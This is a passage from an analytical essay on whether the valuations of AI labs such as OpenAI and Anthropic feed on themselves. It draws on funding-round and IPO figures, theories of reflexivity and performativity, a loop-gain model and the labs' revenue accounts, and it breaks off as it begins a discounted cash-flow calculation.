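# Self-reinforcing valuations of AI labs: their effects on racing, safety spending and forecasts

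## How AI labs are priced and what they do with the money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, train large AI models and sell access to them. Both are among the most highly valued companies in the world. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

A company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by its latest share sale or stock price. People usually read it as a forecast, since investors pay more when they expect more profit. An AI lab's valuation may also be self-reinforcing, because it can help the forecast come true. A lab with a high valuation can raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller part of the company. It can spend the money on computing power and researchers, train better models, earn more revenue and so reach a still higher valuation.

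OpenAI (2026) described most of this cycle when it announced a funding round in March 2026. It called the cycle a "flywheel", in which more computing power leads to better models, better models lead to better products, and better products bring in cash for more computing power. This description omits valuation, although the round itself raised money for the cycle by selling shares.

The cycle matters for AI safety because it could make labs race harder and change how much they spend on making their models safe. It also matters to forecasters who want to use market prices to predict the future of AI, which is harder if the prices also influence that future.

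### How a funding round sets a valuation

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares privately in funding rounds. The company and its main investors negotiate a price per share. That price times the number of existing shares is the pre-money valuation, and adding the new cash gives the post-money valuation. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) works through this calculation for OpenAI. In February 2026 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The whole round came to $122 billion, giving the post-money valuation of $852 billion that OpenAI announced.

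The new investors' share of the company is their cash divided by the post-money valuation, which here is about 14%. At the $300 billion valuation of a year earlier, the same $122 billion would have bought about 41%. A high valuation is useful to a lab because the existing owners give up less of the company for each dollar raised.

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed", but had not received all of the money. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

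The post-money figure also usually overstates a company's value, in AI or any other industry, because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share, and the newest shares usually come with better terms. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2018) illustrates this with the payments company Square. After its fifth large round, the Series E, Square had 253 million common shares and options and 135 million preferred shares. Multiplying all 388 million by the Series E price of $15.46 gives $6 billion. But the Series E shares were preferred shares with protections that the common shares lacked, so a common share was worth less than $15.46.

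A hypothetical example shows how much such protections can matter. Investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a start-up, which puts its post-money valuation at $1 billion. Their shares are senior, so they get their money back before anyone else. If the start-up is later sold for only $200 million, these investors get their $100 million back, and the owners of the other nine-tenths divide the remaining $100 million. A tenth of the company held in common shares would then bring in about $11 million. Part of the investors' original $100 million therefore paid for the protection, but the $1 billion valuation is calculated as if every share had it.

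In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) built a model that values each class of share separately, using the terms in companies' legal filings. They applied it to 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. The working paper, whose totals differ slightly, reports that 14% of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return at a public listing, 24% had given them a veto over a listing at a low price, and 32% had put them ahead of all other investors. After the correction, 65 of the 135 were no longer unicorns.

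The AI labs' valuations are probably overstated by less than the average unicorn's, so applying the same percentage discount to them would be a mistake. The sample predates their large rounds, and seniority is worth little when a company is very unlikely to sell for less than its investors put in. Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 was roughly seven times the total it had raised. Peterson applies the general point about preferred shares to the labs too, but doesn't give a number. Even for the labs, a private valuation is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate of the company's value.

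### What changes when a lab goes public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells ordinary shares to the public and lists them on an exchange. It must first publish its accounts and risks, which Anthropic did in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October. The company and its underwriters, the banks that run the sale, then estimate a price range, collect orders and set one offer price. Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, above the range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, 2026).

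After an IPO, anyone with a brokerage account can help set the price, and it can move quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50 a share, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed the same day at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. The offering consisted of 980 million shares, about one in eighteen of the company's total, so even a public valuation applies the price of a small fraction of the shares to the whole company.

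It does so more reliably than a private round, because the shares are more alike. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares have the same rights except on voting and conversion. The special classes that give votes to its founders, employees and an independent trust have no claim on its profits.

In a listing, a lab receives money only for the shares that it sells itself. According to the S-1, Anthropic gets nothing when existing holders sell theirs. It also gets nothing from later trades on the exchange, so the rise in its valuation from $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion on the first day brought it no cash. To benefit from a higher share price, a lab has to act on it, for example by selling more shares, paying staff or suppliers in shares, or borrowing on better terms.

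### What OpenAI and Anthropic have been worth

The table compares the two labs' valuations with the revenue they reported at about the same time. Most of the figures come from company announcements that Peterson collected. OpenAI's late-2024 revenue is from its March 2026 announcement, and Anthropic's figure for its latest quarter is from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

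| Lab and date | Size of the share sale | Valuation | Revenue, scaled up to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | about $4 billion ($1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024) |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | above $5 billion (August) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion, partly conditional | $852 billion | about $24 billion ($2 billion a month) |
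| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | above $47 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026, close of first trading day | about $81 billion | about $1.75 trillion | about $68 billion ($16.95 billion in the third quarter) |

Up to May 2026 each lab's revenue grew faster than its valuation. Between May and November Anthropic's valuation grew faster than its revenue.

The last column uses run rates. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for instance one month's revenue times twelve. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far higher than its revenue in any year so far. Peterson puts Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 at nearly $4.6 billion, yet its run rate in February 2026 was $14 billion. Both numbers are correct, but the second is what Anthropic would take in over a year if revenue stayed at its recent level.

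The labs may also count sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the lab can record the full price (gross) or the price minus the cloud company's share (net). Peterson notes that the two labs appear to differ on this, and that there is too little public information to convert their figures to the same basis. The difference could be large, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Fried (2026) reported in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*. It is therefore safer to compare one lab's revenue over time than to compare revenue between the two labs.

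The table has no OpenAI entry after March 2026 because OpenAI had not completed another round by early December. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but demand fell short, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had raised a first $11 billion at that lower valuation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

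### What the money buys

AI labs spend their money mainly on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. They also pay researchers and engineers. Safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and training them to behave as intended, uses the same chips and people, so it competes with the lab's other work for both.

Compute is by far the largest of these because a lab needs chips both to train a model, before it earns anything, and to run it once it is on sale. The bill for running it grows with the number of customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about 29%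 of that quarter's revenue. Without that spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion if it could have served the same customers, which it presumably could not.

Staff are expensive too, but there are few of them. Fried puts Anthropic's revenue at $6.6 million per employee. Even if the average employee cost $1 million a year, an illustrative figure, staff costs would be about 15% of revenue.

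The long-term contracts are even larger. Anthropic's first filing listed $637 billion of compute commitments, and the amended version a week later listed $895.4 billion. Many of these contracts require minimum payments however little capacity Anthropic uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and have made no commitments for future years. One supplier, SpaceX, is due to receive up to $3.1 billion a month, though either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. OpenAI's position is similar. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that its chip and data-centre commitments exceeded $665 billion, more than five times the size of its March round.

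No funding round so far has raised enough to cover sums like these. The labs expect to pay most of the bill from future revenue, and they sell shares to cover the shortfall until then. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report of a private presentation in which OpenAI projected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, only about $10 billion less than it had raised in its entire history. This was partly because it had raised $65 billion as recently as May. But the size of the balance also suggests that raised money can be useful before a lab spends it. Suppliers asked to build data centres years ahead will want some sign that the customer can pay, and a large cash balance provides it.

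### Labs inside larger companies

Several of the leading AI developers have no valuation of their own. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs its AI research in-house. Elon Musk's lab xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. Investors can't buy shares in the AI work alone. To invest in DeepMind, they also have to invest in Google's search and advertising business. To invest in xAI, they have to buy shares in a company that also has rockets, satellites and income from renting compute to Anthropic.

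This weakens the cycle in two places. Good news about a model moves the parent's stock price less than it would move a stand-alone lab's, because the model accounts for less of the company's value. Google and Meta can also pay for chips out of advertising profits, so their AI budgets depend less on what investors think of their AI this year. Some of the cycle remains, because these companies also pay employees in shares and can borrow against their size. Google is also tied to the cycle through Anthropic, which it invests in, supplies and competes with. Still, if high valuations drive AI development, the effect should be clearest at OpenAI and Anthropic.

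### Whether the feedback exists, how strong it is and whether it does harm

Arguments about self-reinforcing valuations often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the feedback exists. In principle, a higher valuation could let a lab raise more money by selling the same stake. Showing that this happens in practice requires cases in which a change in valuation caused a change in the lab's funding, compute or staff, rather than a good model causing both.

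The strength of the feedback also matters. Suppose an extra $100 billion of valuation lets a lab create $10 billion of lasting value that it otherwise wouldn't have created. If investors notice and add that $10 billion to the price, the next round creates $1 billion, and the process soon dies out after adding about $11 billion in total. If the first $100 billion instead created another $100 billion, each round would add as much as the last. Both cases involve feedback, but only in the second could a high valuation be enough to make a lab succeed.

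Whether the feedback is harmful depends on how the labs respond to the extra money, not only on how strong the feedback is. Strong feedback might do little damage if the labs spent enough of the proceeds on safety and did not rush, while even weak feedback could do a lot of damage if two labs were nearly level and a little extra money led one of them to cut its testing short.

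## The view that valuations feed on themselves

The idea that a high valuation can help cause the success that later justifies it is much older than AI. Sociologists, traders and economists have each developed a version.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term with a story about an imaginary bank. The Last National Bank is solvent, but in 1932 a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. A bank never holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the rumour comes true once enough people believe it. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

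Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He worried that people would take the outcome as proof that the belief had been right all along, as when a false rumour of insolvency causes a run that ruins a bank. Early investors in a successful AI lab could make the same mistake, because they could not tell from the lab's success how much their own money had contributed to it. Merton also described the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true. A very high valuation could undermine itself in this way, for instance by persuading rivals to spend more.

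Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned the definition into a test of whether a belief helped produce an outcome or only tracked the facts. The belief helped produce the outcome if a different belief would have changed it, with everything else the same. For example, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. If valuing it at half that price, with the same models and staff, would have made its models noticeably worse by November, then the higher valuation helped improve them.

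Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on and think their belief merely reflects reality. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The AI case may not qualify either, because many investors know that their money helps the lab they are betting on. This makes little difference to the labs, which can buy the same chips whether or not investors understand the effect.

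According to the studies that Biggs reviews, runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Large depositors knew more about each bank's condition and kept their money in the sound ones. So even in the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the banks' actual condition seems to have mattered more than rumour.

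### Soros and the conglomerates

George Soros, a hedge fund manager who had studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, applied a similar idea to markets. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from two principles. The first, fallibility, is that people's views of the world are always partly wrong. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on those views and so change the world they are trying to understand. In a stock market, reflexivity means that a company's share price can change the earnings that the price is supposed to reflect.

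His original example was the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s, which he retold in a lecture transcribed by Hedge Fund Alpha. These companies raised their earnings per share by acquiring other companies. They paid with their own shares, so a higher share price let them buy more with each one.

Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 a share. Investors expect fast growth and pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. The conglomerate then buys an ordinary company that also earns $10 million a year but is worth only 10 times earnings, or $100 million. It pays with 3.33 million new shares. It now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have grown by 50%, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for real growth and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to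 $45, and the conglomerate can repeat the process with another company.

| | Shares | Yearly earnings | Earnings per share | Share price at 30 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | $10 million | $1.00 | $30.00 |
| After buying a company that earns $10 million | 13.3 million | $20 million | $1.50 | $45.00 |
| After buying a company that earns $20 million | 17.8 million | $40 million | $2.25 | $67.50 |

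But to keep up the 50% growth, each purchase has to be twice as large as the last. After ten purchases the conglomerate would earn about $10 billion a year and would need to find another company of the same size. Once growth slows, investors may decide that the conglomerate is an ordinary company worth 10 times earnings. If this happened after two purchases, the share price would fall from $67.50 to $22.50. In the text of the same lecture, Soros recalls that the president of one conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told him "I have no audience to play to" when the boom ended.

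The deals in this example created no value. At 10 times earnings, the three businesses are worth $400 million together, the same as they would have been worth apart. But the conglomerate's original shareholders now own $225 million of that instead of $100 million, because the owners of the other two companies accepted overpriced shares.

Soros had described a closer parallel to AI labs in a 1970 investment note on property trusts, which raise money by selling new shares. If a trust has $100 million of assets and 10 million shares, it has $10 of assets per share. If optimistic investors then buy another 10 million shares from it at $15, it has $250 million of assets, or $12.50 per share. At the same rate of return, its earnings per share rise by a quarter. Soros wrote the note 17 years before he published his first book, which is evidence against a common suspicion that he came up with reflexivity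 afterwards to explain his success. CFA Institute's *Soros, Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Importance of Adapting* (2016) describes one investor who had that first impression.

In the trust's case, too, the old shareholders gain at the expense of the new ones, who paid $15 for shares backed by $12.50 of assets. An AI lab could differ from both examples if it can use the extra money to create more value than it spends. For example, a larger training run might produce a model that a smaller budget could not.

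### The option formula that changed its market

The French sociologist Michel Callon claimed more broadly that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy" and does not merely observe it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) calls this performativity and distinguishes four kinds. A model is performative in the "generic" sense if people in markets use it, and in the "effective" sense if using it affects the market. "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the model makes the market behave more like the model, while "counterperformativity" means that using it has the opposite effect.

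MacKenzie's main case is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. The formula calculates what that right should cost from the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price moves. Of these, only volatility can't be observed directly.

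*An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that when Black and Scholes tested their option-pricing formula on a New York broker's records, it matched real prices only roughly. It fitted the first prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula and market prices had become too small to matter economically.

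Traders had helped to close the gap. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were too expensive compared with others on the same share. They sold these and bought the cheaper ones to protect themselves, which pushed prices towards the formula's. Economists can check the fit by running the formula backwards to work out the volatility implied by an option's price. Under the formula, options on the same share that expire on the same day should all have the same implied volatility, and for a while they nearly did.

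The formula also changed the conditions of trading. It assumed unrestricted borrowing and no trading costs, which was far from true in 1973. American rules limited how much of a share purchase a trader could pay for with loans. Regulators relaxed this limit for market makers, the professionals who stand ready to buy and sell, as long as their positions stayed close to what the formula recommended. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that the formula had also rid options of their reputation as gambling.

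The formula fitted option prices less well after 19 October 1987, when futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the probability of such a fall was about 1 in 10 to the power of 160. Since the crash, options with different fixed prices have implied different volatilities, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. The formula's users had probably made the crash worse. Some large funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, based on the same theory, which required them to sell more futures as prices fell. This was sensible for a single fund but dangerous when many did it at once. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reserves that term for cases like this, in which using a model undermines its assumptions.

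The reversal is MacKenzie's best evidence that the formula had not simply been correct all along. If traders had just been slow to learn the correct prices, they should not have abandoned them in 1987. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) likewise concludes that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it.

The Black-Scholes formula probably did move option prices closer to the ones it predicts, but by less than MacKenzie's account implies. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compared option prices from before the formula with modern ones and found much the same patterns in both, including the skew. Modern prices are much closer to the formula's in level, but the main change appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Traders had had little time to learn the formula by then, and competition on a central exchange could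 also explain the change. Chambers, in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, suggests that commodity traders between the wars could already judge a fair option price by intuition.

MacKenzie himself rejects the idea that any formula could have become true just because traders used it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, buyers would have consistently lost money, and other traders would have profited from the error until it disappeared. The same correction should happen with AI labs, but more slowly, because a pessimist has no easy way to bet against a private lab, while traders can bet against an overpriced option within minutes. An inflated valuation could therefore last long enough for the lab to spend the money it raised.

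### Share prices in finance theory

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews theories of how a share price can affect a company, even though the company receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares with each other. Managers may learn from the price, because traders collectively know things that managers don't, such as how much customers will like a product. The price may also influence managers because boards tie their pay to it. The paper concludes that economists should judge prices by how well they guide decisions as well as by how well they forecast profits.

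Subrahmanyam and Titman (2001), in *Feedback from Stock Prices to Cash Flows*, modelled a company whose customers, employees and suppliers use its share price to decide whether to deal with it, so that a higher price brings in business that raises profits. An AI lab is in a similar position, because it needs suppliers to build data centres years ahead and researchers to accept part of their pay in shares.

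Learning from prices can also work against optimism. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, Goldstein and Guembel (2008) considered a trader who sells a company's shares while knowing nothing about it. The price falls, managers take this as bad news and cancel a good project, and the company becomes less valuable. Buying also makes the company less valuable, because it raises the price and encourages managers to invest in bad projects. If labs mainly used their valuations as information about how much to build, an inflated valuation would hurt them. The case for self-reinforcing optimism therefore depends mostly on the resources that a high price brings in.

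### How strong the feedback has to be

A single number, the loop gain g, expresses how strong the feedback is. Suppose that one extra dollar of valuation leads a lab to create g dollars of lasting value that it would not otherwise have created. Investors notice and add g dollars to the price. The lab turns those into another g × g dollars of value, and so on. If g is below 1, an initial dollar of optimism raises the valuation by

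1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

dollars in total. This comes to $1.43 when g is 0.3 and to $5 when g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the valuation keeps rising until something reduces g.

A fraction g of the total rise is real value that the lab has created. That is $4 of the $5 when g is 0.8, but only 43 cents of the $1.43 when g is 0.3. If the initial optimism then disappears but the created value remains, the price loses 20% of its rise in the first case and 70% in the second. So a lab can be badly overpriced even when the feedback is real.

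The total is also very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from $5 to $10. If an analyst could only say that g was between 0.75 and 0.95, the total could be anywhere from $4 to $20.

In practice g will not stay constant. A lab will probably fund its best projects first, so each further dollar should achieve less. Even a runaway loop could end this way.

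A loop can also look strong while creating nothing. Biggs describes Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme in Boston, which promised investors 50% in 45 days. Ponzi made no real investments and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people joined in July alone. Each payment looked like evidence that the scheme worked, but g was zero throughout. Conglomerates were real businesses, yet their rising earnings per share misled investors in a similar way. For an AI lab, the comparable warning sign would be growth that depends on new investment rather than on customers who value the product.

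### From a lab's price to its revenue

In the loop at an AI lab, a higher valuation brings in more money, the money pays for compute and researchers, these produce more capable models, the models earn more revenue, and the revenue raises the valuation again. The loop gain depends on all five links, so one weak link is enough to make the gain small.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, describes a similar loop for AI as a whole. In this framework, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, capability may lead to productivity, and expectations of productivity bring in more finance. Herrera stresses that capability does not guarantee productivity and that finance can grow faster than the returns meant to justify it. The framework is conceptual, and Herrera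 does not estimate how strong any link is.

A rough calculation shows what a strong loop would require. OpenAI sold about 14% of the company in its March 2026 round. If a lab always sells 14%, each extra dollar of valuation brings in 14 extra cents. If it spends all of this on compute and researchers, the loop gain is 0.14 times the value each dollar of spending creates beyond its own cost.

| Value created per extra dollar spent, beyond its cost | Loop gain | Total rise from $1 of optimism |
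|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.07 | $1.08 |
| $2 | 0.28 | $1.39 |
| $5 | 0.70 | $3.33 |
| $7.14 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

A loop gain of 0.8 by this route would require every extra dollar to create about $5.70 beyond its cost. Few companies have unfunded investments that good. If the lab needs a fixed sum and raises exactly that sum at any valuation, the loop gain is zero, because a higher valuation lets its owners give up a smaller share of the company but doesn't give the lab more to spend.

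Labs may be able to support more than 14 cents of spending with each extra dollar of valuation, because a high valuation can also help them sell shares again the next year, borrow more, or persuade suppliers to build data centres before they have the money to pay for them. OpenAI's reported commitments were more than five times the size of its March round. If an extra dollar of valuation supported 50 cents of spending, each dollar spent would have to create only $1.60 of value beyond its cost to give a loop gain of 0.8.

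Raising money early may also help a lab, because it can secure scarce chips and experienced researchers before its rivals do. If customers then mostly choose the best model, a small lead in funding could turn into a large lead in revenue. This is the best reason to think that the feedback is stronger at AI labs than at most companies. Part of one lab's gain would also be another lab's loss, so the loop could be strong for a single lab but weak for the industry as a whole.

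The labs' growth so far fits this account but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the three months after its February 2026 funding round, but a lab with very good models would have attracted both the investors and the customers even if its valuation had no effect on its growth.

### Why the view is hard to test

Critics of performativity have complained that it is too easy to find. Markets consist of what people do, so in some sense people's ideas always shape them. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that this standard is too weak, because a claim that holds for every social practice is not very interesting. The view that AI valuations feed on themselves faces the same objection. Labs can clearly do more with more money, so the view is informative only if it includes an estimate of how much more.

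Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, objects that the theory can explain any result. When a market moves towards a model, the theory's supporters call this performativity, and when it moves away, they call it counterperformativity. The objection is fair when they choose the label after the event. It is weaker against the account of 1987, which proposes forced selling by funds as a specific mechanism that evidence could have contradicted. MacKenzie concedes that a better fit after traders adopt a model does not prove that the model caused it.

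Soros's theory is similarly weak on timing. In the lecture that Hedge Fund Alpha transcribed, he described how a boom eventually reaches a point where the trend reverses. But in a speech at Cambridge, Soros (2010) also held that reflexivity makes events unpredictable, because timeless laws do not determine their course. The theory would fit a boom that ends next month or one that lasts ten years. It is more useful for identifying who is exposed. A company that has to keep selling shares to pay its bills will suffer more from a loss of confidence than one that can pay them from its profits.

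An experiment would settle the matter, and Biggs describes one on music, which found that apparent popularity made songs more popular but that quality also mattered. Salganik and Watts (2007) let people listen to and download songs from a website that showed how often others had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers reversed the ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Downloads of the supposed hits rose and those of the real favourites fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

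Nobody can assign valuations to AI labs at random, so the closest substitute is a change in valuation that has nothing to do with a lab's own models, such as one caused by a general fall in the stock market. If the lab then raises less money and builds less than it had planned, while demand for its products holds up, the lower valuation itself probably contributed to the cutback.

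## The view that valuations follow revenue

A simpler explanation for the labs' valuations than feedback is that customers are paying more and more for AI, and investors price the companies accordingly. On this view, a lab's valuation has little effect on its revenue, so a lab valued at half as much would have sold about as much AI.

If this view is right, valuations should rise roughly in line with revenue and fall when revenue falls short of expectations. The labs should also have many customers whose payments cover a growing share of their costs, and the future revenue needed to justify current valuations should be achievable.

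### Anthropic's accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders mostly had to judge Anthropic by the run rates it chose to announce. Its prospectus then gave full accounts, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. Rijo points out that the 2026 figures, unlike the annual ones, are unaudited.

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, an operating loss of about $8.1 billion. The next three quarters were very different. The figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, and from Rijo. The first-quarter compute cost and operating result are half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

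| 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The compute cost includes training new models as well as running existing ones, so this ratio probably understates the profit on each sale.

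Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its own adjusted figure leaves out both this charge and the cost of paying staff in shares. By that measure, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The fall is more informative than the margin's level, because the measure excludes pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders. The net loss over nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

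Anthropic's growth seems to come mostly from paying customers rather than new investment. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and the five largest customers brought in only about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic also kept growing even though price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some of its large customers are presumably start-ups spending their own investors' money, so part of the demand could disappear if AI investment dried up.

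OpenAI's accounts fit the view less well. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, which reached the public through a journalist rather than a filing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It also had real customers, but their payments covered well under half of its costs.

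### Why OpenAI's revenue fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

In late September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion (*Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later the figure was $50 billion. The difference came from how OpenAI counts sales made through partners, not from any loss of customers (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

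If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the lab's revenue is $100 under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting, but its profit is the same. Anthropic uses the gross method for these sales, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

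Which lab looks more expensive can depend on whether its valuation is compared with gross or net revenue. At its recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 18 times its gross revenue and 25 times its net revenue. Anthropic was worth about 22 times its gross run rate at the end of its first trading day, which makes it more expensive than OpenAI on a gross basis. According to Peterson, cloud marketplaces took about 16% of the sales made through them in 2025, or 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue. If that share still holds, Anthropic was worth about 23 times its net revenue, slightly less than OpenAI's multiple.

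Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI stocks fell on news of the correction. Investors evidently care about revenue, although here they were reacting to a change in how OpenAI's sales were counted.

### Valuation and revenue across funding rounds

Anthropic's valuation was about 37 times its run rate in September 2025, 27 times in February 2026 and 21 times in May. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports that the run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October. This is higher than the $68 billion implied by third-quarter revenue because Anthropic was still growing, and it is more comparable with the earlier figures, which were also run rates. Between May and November, Anthropic's run rate grew by about 72% and its valuation by 81%, though the valuation had grown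 by only 55% at the offer price, before the first day of trading.

Over the whole period, revenue growth more than accounts for the rise in Anthropic's valuation. If investors had kept paying 37 times the run rate, Anthropic would have been worth almost $3 trillion in November. OpenAI's ratio of valuation to run rate also fell, from about 75 in March 2025 to 36 a year later and 25 in the autumn of 2026. Ratios would be expected to fall if investors pay a high multiple for fast growth and a lower one as the growth arrives.

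Anthropic's revenue beat even its own forecast. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that the company expected up to $18 billion for 2026, but it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months. The $183 billion valuation of September 2025, which may have looked extravagant at the time, was only a little over twice the run rate of October 2026.

Expected valuations also fell when growth slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026), an AFP report, said the slowdown had cut the expected valuation from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the revenue news. Two days before that report, Tully still gave an expected range of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. According to *Anthropic Files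 Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prediction markets implied that the third-quarter figure lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks traders already knew about the company's difficult quarter. A general sell-off of AI stocks had also begun by the time Anthropic set its price range in November.

### How much future revenue the prices require

Even a steady ratio of price to revenue could be too high. Peterson therefore calculated the revenue each lab would need in ten years' time to justify its valuation, which was $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

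The calculation rests on free cash flow, the money left after operating costs, taxes and investment. A company is worth the sum of its future free cash flows, each discounted because investors prefer money now and want to be paid for risk. In symbols:

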